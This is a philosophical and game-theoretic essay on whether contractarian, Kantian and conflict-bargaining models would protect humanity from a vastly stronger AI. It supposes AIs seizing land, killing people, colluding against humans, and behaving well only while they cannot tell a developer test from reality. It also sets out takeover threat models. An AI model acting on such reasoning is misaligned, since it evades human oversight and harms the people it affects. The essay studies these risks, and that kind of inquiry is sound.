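Contractarians cannot appeal to a veil of ignorance to answer the vulnerability objection. According to that objection, their theory implies that a severely disabled person who can neither help nor harm anyone has no claims of justice. Such a person plainly has such claims, the argument goes, so justice must be something other than mutual advantage. Brian Barry argued along these lines in *Theories of Justice* (1989). A year later, Allen Buchanan contrasted justice as reciprocity with a "subject-centered" justice, in which people's claims rest on their needs and capacities instead of their usefulness to others.

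The same reductio applies to AI. If contractarianism implies that an AI would do people no wrong by killing them all, that counts against contractarianism. Barry, Buchanan and Nussbaum argued on behalf of the disabled, not themselves, and anyone who accepted their argument then can apply it to AI without special pleading. This answers a sceptic who might suspect people of finding it persuasive only because they would now be the victims.

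Some contractarians accept that the powerful owe nothing to the powerless. Chad Van Schoelandt (2022) reports in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* that Gauthier recommends "trusting theory rather than intuition" and asks what weight an intuition could have if morality belongs to rational choice. This position is less callous than it may seem, because people have been equally confident of moral intuitions that later looked like prejudice. A contractarian who adds duties towards people who can offer nothing in return also can't justify those duties to the strong by appealing to anything the strong want.

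A contractarian does not have to abandon the people her theory leaves out. Many severely disabled people have loving relatives, who can insist that any agreement protect their disabled family members. Anyone who might become disabled also has a selfish reason to support some social insurance. The contractarian can say, with Hume, that kindness covers the remaining cases and that not everything good should be called justice.

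Both of these reassurances may fail when the excluded party is the whole human race. People would have no stronger relatives to speak for them, unless some of the AIs happened to care about them. An AI also cannot become a disabled human, so it has no reason to insure itself against that. A contractarian could still hold her position and treat it as a warning not to build anything that has no need to bargain with us. That would be good advice, but if she gives it because the deaths of eight billion people would be terrible, she is relying on a value that her theory does not supply.

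### The Provider-Recipient game

Peter Vanderschraaf tries to save justice as mutual advantage without accepting that the helpless have no claims. His answer, which he introduced in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* and developed in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), is a game in which self-interested players support people who can never contribute. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, explains how it works:

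1. Members of a community meet in pairs, with a different partner each round, and no fixed last round.
2. In each round chance makes some members active and others inactive. An active member is either a provider or an active recipient.
3. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer to the partner.
4. An active recipient can accept the offer or refuse it, and refusing destroys the good, so that neither partner gets anything. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider is free to keep it all.

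A selfish provider will be tempted to keep everything when the partner is inactive. In Vanderschraaf's solution, other members punish this later. Members are guilty if they have ever offered an innocent partner less than half, and innocent otherwise. Providers give half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept what an innocent provider offers, but refuse a guilty provider's offer even when it is generous.

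Here is an example, with invented numbers, of why cheating fails. Suppose the good is worth 10 and each member spends a quarter of the rounds in each of four positions: providing for an inactive partner, providing for an active one, receiving while active, and receiving while inactive. An innocent member gets 5 every round. A provider who keeps the whole good from an inactive partner gets 10, a gain of 5, but is guilty from then on. A guilty member gets 10 when providing for an inactive partner and nothing in the other three positions, which averages 2.5 a round instead of 5. Cheating therefore gains 5 once and loses an average of 2.5 in each later round, so a provider who expects more than two later rounds loses by cheating.

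Someone who is always inactive never makes an offer, and so can never become guilty. They receive half the good from every innocent provider they meet. The providers need not feel any affection for this person. Providers share because other members, who can harm them, would otherwise turn against them. In game theory this is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to behave differently.

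In the main version of the game, everyone able to provide is sometimes inactive, and on average they do better if all providers share with inactive partners than if none do. Vanderschraaf also considers someone who meets only inactive partners when providing, and so loses out under the rule more often than others do. According to Eriksson, even this person does better by sharing with everyone than by sharing only with active recipients, if they are inactive themselves more than 29.29% of the time. An AI with backups, spare power and nobody able to interrupt it might never be inactive.

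### Whether the players would choose this rule

Eriksson accepts that the game shows how rational egoists could share with the helpless, but she doubts that they would. People who are sometimes inactive have good reason to protect the temporarily inactive, but they can usually tell who will never contribute. If they exclude those people, they have the same amount to divide among fewer people. Eriksson also points out that a suitable system of punishment could uphold almost any behaviour. The players would need a selfish reason to set up this particular system, and she thinks Vanderschraaf does not provide one.

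Sugden makes the point with a simpler game whose results are easy to calculate. He based it on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for anyone off sick. In each period one worker, picked at random, is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers who fail to contribute when they should lose their good standing, and the others need not help them until they have contributed again. To include the vulnerable, Sugden adds some people who fall sick as often as the rest but can never contribute, and he stipulates that they are always in good standing.

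Suppose there are ten people, one of whom can never contribute. Each contribution takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the person who is sick. An able worker is sick one period in ten and then receives contributions from the eight other able workers, worth 24 in total, or 2.4 per period on average. The same worker contributes in the other nine periods, giving up 0.9 per period on average. The scheme therefore leaves each able worker 1.5 better off per period than having no scheme. If the nine able workers exclude the tenth person, each of them contributes in only eight periods out of ten and gains 1.6. Able workers do much better including the helpless person than having no scheme, but a perfectly selfish worker would prefer exclusion because it adds another 0.1 per period.

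Sugden agrees that including the vulnerable can be an equilibrium, but he denies that it is to everyone's advantage. Two farmers who help each other with the harvest both benefit, and they could agree to do so without any wider community. A person who could give help would never reach such an agreement with someone who could not. Sugden thinks people would nevertheless include the vulnerable naturally. It is "a small mental step" from the rule that healthy workers should contribute to the rule that workers should contribute if they can. Or people may find it inhumane to refuse help to those who cannot meet the entry requirements through no fault of their own. Once the new rule exists, self-interest is enough to keep people to it. Sugden calls the result an obligation of humanity, and he is not sure why anyone should mind that it is not an obligation of justice.

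For people who depended on AIs, it would not matter what the help was called, as long as they got it. But both of the ways Sugden gives for including the vulnerable depend on the players' psychology. Human beings extend rules to similar cases and feel sorry for those the rules leave out, and an AI might do neither. Eriksson suggests a related explanation of why people share with the permanently disabled. She thinks that during human evolution it was not worth the effort to keep track of who would recover, so we developed a general habit of sharing. An AI could keep track of that with almost no effort.

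Eriksson also accuses Vanderschraaf of bringing in moral assumptions that his theory does not allow. Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for building property rights into the bargaining situation, yet he replaces the requirement that people contribute with the weaker requirement that they contribute if they can. Eriksson objects that selfish players would have no reason to prefer this weaker requirement. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, similarly worries that Vanderschraaf goes outside the bounds of mutual advantage, as he accuses others of doing. Vanderschraaf himself has argued that without a contribution requirement the theory may include too many beings, such as embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. People living among superhuman AIs would benefit greatly from the more inclusive version if the AIs adopted it.

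Van Schoelandt distinguishes three charges that critics often conflate. The first is that a morality of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable. Vanderschraaf's game answers this charge, since one example of such protection is enough to show that it is possible. The second is that such a morality does not guarantee protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this and says its defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. The third is that protection is improbable, which he treats as a question for further research into what makes it more or less likely.

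The critics' demand for a guarantee seems more reasonable than this allows. They want a guarantee about what people owe one another, not a guarantee that people will behave well, which no moral theory can give. On most views of justice, everyone is due the same basic concern wherever questions of justice arise, even in communities that have settled on a harsher rule. If Sugden's nine workers agree to exclude the tenth, a critic can call the exclusion unjust, but a contractarian who accepts whatever the players agree to must deny that it is.

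### One dominant AI, or several

Vanderschraaf's result depends on other able parties who will punish a provider for refusing to share. A single dominant AI would face none. It would always be the provider, so it would never need half of somebody else's good, and its partners would always be inactive, unable to destroy the good it held. In the invented numbers, it could keep 10 every round and lose nothing by being guilty. The result would then give it no reason to share. If people could still spoil what the AI produces, they would be active recipients, and the AI would have to take account of their power to do so, rather than their innocence.

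If there were several AIs of similar strength, they could punish one that mistreated people by refusing to deal with it. This does not make such punishment likely, because they could just as well agree to punish only offences against each other, and the calculation about the ten workers suggests that they would gain by doing so. Vanderschraaf expects human communities to limit membership to humans because that is the most conspicuous place to draw the line. By the same reasoning, a community of AIs might find it natural to draw the line around AIs, since humans would be extremely easy to tell apart from them.

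People might still benefit from an arrangement among AIs that was not made for their sake. When governments agree to restrict whaling, each owes it to the others to comply, and the whales benefit without being parties to the treaty. If some AIs cared about people, they could ask the other AIs to spare people as a condition of cooperating on other things. Van Schoelandt notes that this kind of protection would not satisfy some critics, because the vulnerable would have no claim to it themselves. It would also end if the AIs that cared about people stopped caring, or lost the power to insist on that condition.

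Another possible response is to look harder for something the weak contribute. Eriksson reviews several such suggestions about disabled people, and few of them work well for humans facing an AI. One is that society's arrangements determine whether an impairment disables someone, so the strong could change those arrangements to let more people be useful. A selfish agent will do that only if it gains more from the extra work than it loses by making the changes. Another is that the helpless contribute by not breaking the law, but the value of their restraint to others depends on how much damage they could do. Eriksson also considers the idea that the vulnerable could earn their share by giving love and care. She dislikes making anyone's life depend on how loved they can make someone else feel, partly because it would let the stronger party abuse them at will. An AI that kept people alive for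 their affectionate company could abuse them in the same way.

### Standing that does not depend on strength

Immanuel Kant and the contractualists hold that the weak have moral standing even if they are neither useful nor dangerous. Kant thinks a being has dignity because it can govern itself by reason. Hume describes his creatures as rational, so Kant would say that people owe them respect, however weak they are. Contractualists reach the same conclusion because the creatures, like the people in the valley, could reasonably reject principles that leave them at the mercy of the strong.

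Kant's rule that we act only on principles we could will everyone to follow is less helpful than it looks. Livingston and Risse (2019), in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, explain it as a kind of generalisation test, which rules out stealing because there would be no property if everybody stole. An AI that did not depend on anyone's respect for property could accept that outcome. Kant also argues that a prosperous man who wishes no one ill but declines to help people in trouble cannot will that everyone do the same, because he may need help himself one day. That reason fails for an agent that would never need help, much as Hobbes's argument from mutual danger fails for one that humans could not endanger.

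Kant's other well-known formula is to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. It does not refer to the agent's needs. An AI that cleared the valley would not exactly be using the inhabitants as a means, since they would only be in its way. But the formula also requires treating them as ends, and an agent that gives no weight to their homes and lives is not doing so.

In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls bases equal standing on a minimum capacity for moral personality, and says that having more of it gives nobody a greater claim. He compares this to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it, however near the centre they are. This offers an answer to the worry that basing standing on reason would invite an AI to look down on people, whose reasoning would be feeble by its standards. To exclude people, the AI would need some reason for raising the minimum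 other than its own superior intelligence.

In his later work Rawls describes the minimum for personhood as two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI could in principle have both without being able to feel anything. It would then be a person with its own claims on us. They do not think it should have exactly the same rights and duties as humans, because it would differ from us in its identity over time, its conditions for survival and its motives for cooperating. A Hobbesian would worry mainly about the difference in motives.

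Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think today's AI systems have the two moral powers, or that later ones will acquire them on their own. Designers would most likely have to build them in. So an AI could be very capable and still have no sense of justice. The people in the valley would be persons entitled to justice, but the AI destroying their homes might be no more answerable than a flood. In that case, whoever built and released it would be mainly responsible for the wrong.

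Livingston and Risse use Kant and Hume to discuss what machines would owe humans. If Kant was right that moral principles come from reason, a superintelligent machine might grasp them better than people do and behave better too. If Hume was right that reason does not tell us what to care about, the machine's intelligence would not protect people. They add that, on Scanlon's view of morality, an AI might recognise human life as deserving respect. In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Risse allows that people may one day live with machines morally superior to them, but calls this highly speculative.

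Kant and Hume disagree about whether seeing that an act is wrong is enough to move an agent not to do it. Some people read moral philosophy and don't change their behavior, which is some evidence for Hume. If Kant or Scanlon is right about what people are owed, step 5 is false, and the AI would wrong the valley's inhabitants by clearing their land. But step 4 could still be true, and the inhabitants would then be relying on the AI to want to do right, or on somebody else to force it to.

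## What a threat is worth in models of conflict

Hobbes said that the weakest can kill the strongest, but he didn't say how likely they are to succeed. Political scientists can put a number on such a threat with a simple model of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) set out the model's standard form to explain why rational sides ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

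In his example, two people bargain over $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Neither will accept less than $30, and any split between 31–69 and 69–31 leaves both better off than a fight would.

### The bargaining range

Now suppose an AI and humanity are bargaining over something worth 1 in total, such as the Earth's land. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would cost the AI c, whether it won or lost. The AI can expect p − c from a war, so it will reject any settlement that gives it less. The most that people can keep is what remains:

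1 − (p − c) = 1 − p + c.

If the two sides are equally strong, with p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, people can keep a share of up to 0.6. If the AI is almost sure to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, with p = 0.99 and c = 0.001, they can keep up to 0.011. If the Earth's land were divided this way, all of humanity would have at most a territory about the size of Iran.

These figures are the most that people could get in a bargain. People would also lose something by fighting, say h, so they would accept as little as 1 − p − h. An AI that could make a final offer and stick to it would push them down to that lower limit. In the unequal case the limit is zero for any h above 0.01, because people would then expect to lose more than they gained by fighting and would give up everything to avoid it.

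The formula separates two protections that Hobbes did not distinguish. People are protected by their chance of winning, 1 − p, and by the harm they can do while losing, c. Equality is enough to give the AI reason to accept a generous settlement, since at p = 0.5 people can keep at least half the prize. But equality isn't necessary. If the AI were certain to win, but the war would wreck power stations worth 0.4 of the prize, people could still keep up to 0.4.

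Fearon points out that c measures the cost of war relative to the value of winning. Suppose people can do 50 units of damage to an AI. If the land at stake is worth 100 units to the AI, c is 0.5. If better technology lets the AI get 50,000 units out of the same land, c falls to 0.001, although people can still do just as much damage. An AI that wanted little from the land would have a large c even if nobody could do it much damage.

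People could also keep more if the AI disliked risk. If it valued a share at the square root of its size, for example, a war with p = 0.99 and c = 0.001 would be worth 0.989 to it, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.989², or 0.978. People could then keep 0.022, which is twice as much as before but still very little.

### The paradox of power

So far p has been a given number, but it depends on how hard each side fights. The economist Jack Hirshleifer noticed that a poorer side often has reason to fight harder, and so improves its position relative to a richer one. He called this the paradox of power.

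His model uses a contest success function, a formula that turns fighting effort into a share of the prize. If the AI puts F₁ into fighting and people put in F₂, the AI's share is

F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. A side that makes twice the effort of its rival gets two-thirds of the prize when m = 1 and 94% when m = 4. Each side divides its resources between fighting and production. Everything both sides produce goes into a common pot, which they share according to the formula. The table shows the outcome when each side makes its best choice given what the other does.

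| Resources (AI, people) | m | Spent on fighting (AI, people) | Total output | People's share | People end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 25 | 1 | 25, 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75, 25 | 4 | 34.6, 25 | 40.4 | 21% | 8.7 |
| 99, 1 | 1 | 9, 1 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99, 1 | 4 | 3.3, 1 | 95.7 | 0.9% | 0.8 |

When fighting is indecisive, people who start with 1% of the resources end with 10% of the output. Anything they produced themselves would add almost nothing to total output, so they spend everything they have on fighting for a share of what the AI makes. The AI could overpower them by spending more, but it would produce one unit less for each extra unit it spent on fighting. When fighting is decisive, the AI needs to spend only 3.3 units to hold them to less than 1%. The poorer side catches up completely if the richer one has no more than (2 + m)/m times its resources. That limit is three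 times when m = 1 and one and a half times when m = 4.

Experimenters have tested this prediction on people. It would probably give little comfort against a superhuman agent, which would have the advantage in skill as well as wealth. Extra effort can make up for a lack of wealth much more easily than for a lack of skill. Suppose both sides have 50 units and m = 1, but each unit the AI spends on fighting is as effective as 100 spent by people. People then spend about 45 units on fighting and end with 4.5, while the AI spends 4.5 and ends with 45.

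In Hirshleifer's model, neither side can eliminate the other, either. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) notes that economists' models of conflict generally include the choice between arms and consumption but no decision to attack, whereas political scientists' models usually do the opposite. He combines the two and finds that a threat can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. If both sides are patient and attackers have no special advantage, at least one side prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller fraction of resources than the two sides would otherwise spend on defence for ever. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war".

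An AI that had to guard its cables against saboteurs every year might reason in the same way. If guarding the cables took 3% of its output forever and removing the saboteurs would take only 1%, people's ability to sabotage the cables would give the AI a reason to attack. A threat protects people best if it doesn't reduce the AI's output until the AI attacks.

### Promises from a party whose power is rising

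The bargaining range exists whenever war is destructive, but the two sides may be unable to agree on a settlement within it. The most important obstacle for AI is the commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms.

Suppose people and an AI are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and leave the rest to the winner. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and will be 0.9 from next year on. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year forever. If they wait, the AI will insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, leaving them no more than 0.28. The AI would promise them more than 0.56 a year forever to avoid the war, but nothing would make it keep the promise. It can give them the whole prize this year, but if they care enough about the future, that won't make up for losing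 half of what they could expect from fighting in every later year, so they will attack.

In Powell's model, patient states fight if the rise in one side's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that would survive a war, is greater than the fraction that war would destroy. In this example, the chance rises by 0.6 and 0.8 of the prize would survive, so the product is 0.48, well above the 0.2 that would be destroyed. The states fight even if neither misunderstands the other. Fearon adds that the declining side has enough reason to fight if it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to rival states, one of which might attack to stop the other from building superintelligence first.

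A rising power can sometimes avoid the war by limiting its own growth. An AI that expected people to strike might accept a cap on its capabilities, provided people could verify it. Slow change also keeps the peace. Powell describes a result of Fearon's about bargaining over things that are sources of power, such as territory. If each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the two sides never fight. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and each time the weaker side is just willing to yield. People could lose nearly everything to an AI in this way without fighting ever becoming worthwhile.

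A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate. Suppose each side wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if it waits, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. Each must then get at least 0.6 from peace, which is impossible when there is only 1 to share. The example puts numbers on what Hobbes called "anticipation". Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself, since the powers that fought in 1914 had previously lived at peace with the same weapons.

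All these reasons for people to attack depend on a fair chance of winning. The reasons would be strongest while an AI was dangerous but still beatable. Once its victory was nearly certain, people would gain nothing by striking first and would have to accept whatever peace the AI offered.

### Whether people and AIs would fight or settle

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that the usual causes of war would be unusually strong between people and AIs of roughly human power. One cause is disagreement about who would win. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, people think they have a 0.6 chance, and war would do each side damage equal to 0.1 of what is in dispute. The AI will demand at least 0.7 of it and people at least 0.5, so no split satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory,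 there are no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently. People who think of AIs as docile tools may also assume that humans cannot lose.

He also expects large and sudden shifts in power as AI systems improve, perhaps by improving themselves. The obvious remedies are hard to negotiate because they also shift power. Letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little more powerful, and installing an off-switch would make it weaker. A war might also be hard to limit. Human armies spare each other's civilians partly because both sides have civilians, but an AI might have nothing comparable for people to spare.

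The case for commitment problems seems stronger than the case for disagreement. As Goldstein acknowledges, a war's outcome can be hard to predict even when both sides predict the same one. Even if all his conditions hold, war is not certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether any particular war starts is partly a matter of chance.

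Goldstein excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than people, because models of conflict have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills". A reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, the post in which he introduced the paper, remarked that even if ants could bargain with people, most of their survival problem would remain. But the formula still gives an answer in this case. As p approaches 1 and c approaches 0, the most that people can keep approaches nothing.

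Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, draws a more hopeful lesson from Fearon. People with different values mostly manage to live together because, under a working legal system, they usually gain more from trade than from theft or violence. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could make more of them by buying wire than by starting a fight that might get it switched off. Barnett concludes that rational parties with different values will usually compromise if the law gives them something to gain from compromising.

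This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that different goals must lead to war, but it is much less reassuring about what people would get. A compromise only has to be better for both sides than fighting, and surrender can meet that condition. If the AI in the valley were certain to win, it could offer the inhabitants a painless death in return for not damaging the bulldozers. They might prefer this to a painful death, and in the model this would be a successful bargain.

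Barnett also argues that as people become weaker, AIs will have less reason to harm them, just as hunter-gatherers seldom obstruct anyone's plans today. This holds for harm done out of fear, but not for harm done to take land, which many hunter-gatherers have suffered.

### People as allies of one AI against another

Hobbes expected the weak to protect themselves by confederacy, and people might find allies among the AIs. Suppose AI A has a strength of 50, AI B has 49 and people have 2. If the stronger coalition always wins, people decide the outcome, because B can beat A only with their help. But if A has 60 and B has 39, A wins whatever people do. People decide the outcome only when the gap between the AIs is smaller than people's strength. If the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, this happens only 4% of the time.

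If fighting is indecisive (m = 1 in the contest formula), people's help is worth about 1% of the prize to B, whether or not the two AIs are closely matched. It raises B's chance of beating A from 49.5% to 50.5% when they are closely matched, and from 39.4% to 40.6% when they are not. Decisive fighting is bad for weak people who fight alone, but it can make them very valuable to one of two evenly matched AIs.

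Even then, the AIs could join forces against people. If AIs A and B have strengths of 50 and 49 and people have 2, any two parties can beat the third. Suppose B agrees to share the prize equally with people. A can offer B 60% to change sides, and people can then make A a better offer. No agreement is safe unless its members can bind themselves to it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers agents that verifiably constrain their own later actions, for instance by handing over to a successor with fixed instructions. If AIs could verify each other's constraints and people could not, the alliance between the AIs would probably be the one to last.

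A pivotal position is also worth little if several human groups compete to fill it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a supplier that an AI can replace with an identical one gets only what it would have had without an agreement. Three countries that could each supply the missing 2 units of strength would undercut one another.

If people helped B defeat A, the commitment problem would return, because B would no longer need them and A was the only party that could have made B keep its word. People would therefore do better to preserve a balance between the AIs than to help either win. An AI that understood this might not value them much as allies.

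### Fear of something stronger

The Melians told Athens that it might need mercy itself one day. A similar argument says that an AI should treat people well because it may eventually meet something stronger, which will judge it by its conduct. Let k be what the AI gives up by sparing people, L what it would lose if a stronger party punished it, and q the chance that mistreating people would bring this punishment. Restraint pays if

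qL > k.

Sparing people might take less than a billionth of a superhuman agent's resources, so restraint could be worthwhile even if q is tiny. But the same reasoning must allow for a stronger party that would punish restraint, perhaps because it despised waste. If the chance of meeting such a party is r, restraint is worthwhile only if (q − r)L > k. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that a stronger party is more likely to favour mercy than to punish it, and a small k is not such a reason. How convincing the argument is depends on who the stronger party might be.

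An AI might have reason to fear its successor. Barnett suggests that AIs could adopt norms against harming less capable agents because newer systems will overtake them too, much as people protect the old partly because they expect to grow old. For this to work on Hobbesian reasoners, each generation must expect the next to punish those who broke the norm. That could continue as long as no generation knew it was the last. But an AI that had reached the limits of technology would have no successor to fear, and an AI that designed its own successor could give it the same goals. AIs could also adopt a norm that protected outdated AIs but not people.

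The fear is better founded if the stronger party is a rival that already exists, but either side can have reputational reasons to fight. Fearon notes that a leader may fight a costly war over a small matter because conceding would look weak to others. An AI watched by rivals might crush a human revolt for the same reason. Among weaker groups, Fearon mentions the Finns and the Chechens, who may have fought losing wars against a larger power to show that they were hard to subjugate. People fighting a final war against a single AI would lack this motive because they would face no later opponents.

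The last possibility is an observer the AI cannot detect, such as developers who have placed it in a realistic test. This is the most credible version for present systems, since developers do test them and could retrain or delete one that behaved badly. This possibility would restrain a Hobbesian reasoner only while the reasoner could not tell a test from a real situation. An AI that had watched its developers lose control of the power supply would have good evidence that it was no longer being tested.

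### Secure rights as a reason not to attack

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes removing the AI's reason to attack instead of making an attack worse for the AI. She thinks the main reason for an AI takeover would be people's ability to turn AIs off. She would therefore give sufficiently advanced AIs a right to continuity, which would make deleting them a crime, and a right to own their weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and the computing power they need to exist. An AI that was already secure would find a violent takeover inefficient.

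In the bargaining model, these rights make peace more valuable to the AI. Suppose an AI has a 0.2 chance of winning a war but would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won, so that attacking is worth 0.1. If its developers may delete it at any time, peace might be worth only 0.05 to it, and it will attack. If rights raise that value to 0.15, it won't. The proposal makes good sense for an AI that acts out of fear and could easily lose.

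Giving an AI rights to keep the peace works less well as the AI grows stronger. When p is 0.99 and c is 0.001, peace has to be worth 0.989 of everything, and security and some computers are worth far less than that. The rights may also increase p. If an AI that nobody may switch off has a 0.3 chance of winning instead of 0.2, attacking becomes worth 0.2, and the 0.15 it gets from peace is no longer enough. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press them for more.

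Sekatskaya addresses why an AI would stay loyal once it had its rights. She hopes that AIs will come to hold some human values as their own. This would be care or something close to it, not a product of the bargain. She also expects several AIs to police one another, since each would be in danger if one of them took over. That would protect people from a single AI that rebelled, but not from AIs that agreed to revoke human rights and keep their own.

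Her remaining reason is that AIs need people to maintain power grids, supply chains and legal institutions, so a war would endanger the AIs' own existence. This dependence gives people leverage while it lasts. She concedes that an advanced system might eventually use robots for all physical operations, but asks why it would start a war when it could coexist securely. The AI in the valley already has its own robots and power stations, and its reason for starting a war would be to get the land.

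## What trade is worth when one side can do everything better

People who can no longer hurt a superhuman AI might still be useful to it, even if it could do all their work better. Economists have long argued that someone can be worse at everything and still be worth trading with.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose one of the AI's machines can make 100 chips or 50 lengths of cable in an hour, and a person in the valley can make 1 chip or 5 lengths of cable. The machine makes chips a hundred times as fast as the person and cable ten times as fast. It would need six minutes to make five lengths of cable, and in that time it could make 10 chips. If the person offers five lengths for 5 chips, the machine can make those chips in three minutes, so the AI saves three minutes by trading. The person gets 5 chips for an hour's work instead of 1. Any price between 0.2 and 2 chips a length leaves both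 sides better off.

This is the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Comparative advantage depends on how much of one good each side gives up to make the other, which economists call the opportunity cost. The machine gives up 2 chips to make a length of cable and the person gives up only a fifth of a chip, so the person has the comparative advantage in cable. Unless the two sides' opportunity costs are equal, even the worse producer has a comparative advantage in something.

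The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, used this principle to answer technologists who are certain that AI will put a lot of people out of work. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could do $1,000 worth of a doctor's work in an hour, and a human doctor only $200 worth. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the hour produces $2,200. If the AI sees the patient instead, the hour produces $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn at something else, which is less than $200.

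Technologists often reply that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that the more AI there is, the richer society becomes and the more it will pay for AI's best uses, so it stays wasteful to use AI for its worst ones. His argument relies on computing power always being limited and human brains using none of it. He concludes only that well-paid human work is possible. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level.

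### What the theorem leaves out

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theorem depends on simplifying assumptions that break down with strong AI, including that nobody steals. The theorem compares trading with having no dealings at all, but an AI might also be able to steal the cable. In the example, stealing it saves the AI six minutes, while buying it saves three.

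Theft only works on things that already exist, though. Katja Grace (2023) disputes the claim that a superhuman AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She argues that ants could do many jobs we would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, and that we can get hardly any of this by force. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, so for $5 worth of sugar it might work and could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. In her view, what prevents this trade is the lack of a common language. Nobody can explain a job to an ant or offer it payment, and an ant may not be able to keep a promise it made five minutes ago.

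An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle would not apply. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* suggests there would still be some difficulty, because a superintelligent AI would probably have options that human concepts describe poorly. In one of its stories, humans who serve ants learn to tell them where food and predators are, but cannot explain infectious disease to them. Such a gap would rule out some contracts between people and AI, but not simple ones such as an order for cable.

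Grace concedes that we may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, since ants can do things that we can't. Even then, she says, someone without skills can add value by moving out of the way. But the AI would pay no more for this than it would cost to remove them. In the earlier valley example, taking the land by force costs the AI 6 units once it has hardened its power lines, so it would pay the inhabitants at most 6 to leave quietly, and less as their power to resist shrank.

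The theorem also leaves out the time it takes to deal with the weaker party. The AI has to explain the job, wait for a much slower partner and check the results. If this takes four minutes of machine time for every five lengths of cable, buying them for 5 chips takes the AI a minute longer than making them itself. If it takes more than six minutes, the AI would be better off refusing the cable even as a gift.

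### The cost of keeping people alive

The most serious omission is upkeep. People use land, food and energy, which an AI may be able to use more productively. Suppose the energy that keeps Smith's doctor fed, housed and warm for an hour could instead run a second batch of computing power. The doctor produces $200 and the computing would produce $2,000, so the energy is worth ten times as much when used for computing. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but it doesn't help her. Smith recognises this exception, writing that if more computing power requires only more energy, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI.

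Smith doubts that it will come to this. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have barely changed, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of computing. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that the real economic danger is that AI might use up the land and energy people need, and he called for laws to prevent this. Such laws would work only if governments could enforce them against the AI. Smith assumes throughout that humans own the AI, though he worries that it will demand to own itself.

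In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to wages if computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless more of that work gets done or its price rises without limit. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while other work, such as hospitality, may be merely desirable. Restrepo proves that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only humans did one of these kinds of work, and their number stayed fixed, the rest of the economy would outgrow them.

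Once AI does the same work as people, its costs limit their wages. In the cable example, an hour of a person's work saves six minutes of machine time, so no employer would pay more for that hour than the 10 chips a machine could make in those six minutes. Building a thousand more machines doesn't change that limit, but it makes the 10 chips a tiny part of what the economy produces. Restrepo finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero. He cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, while all human brains together perform perhaps 10²⁸ on the highest estimate he uses.

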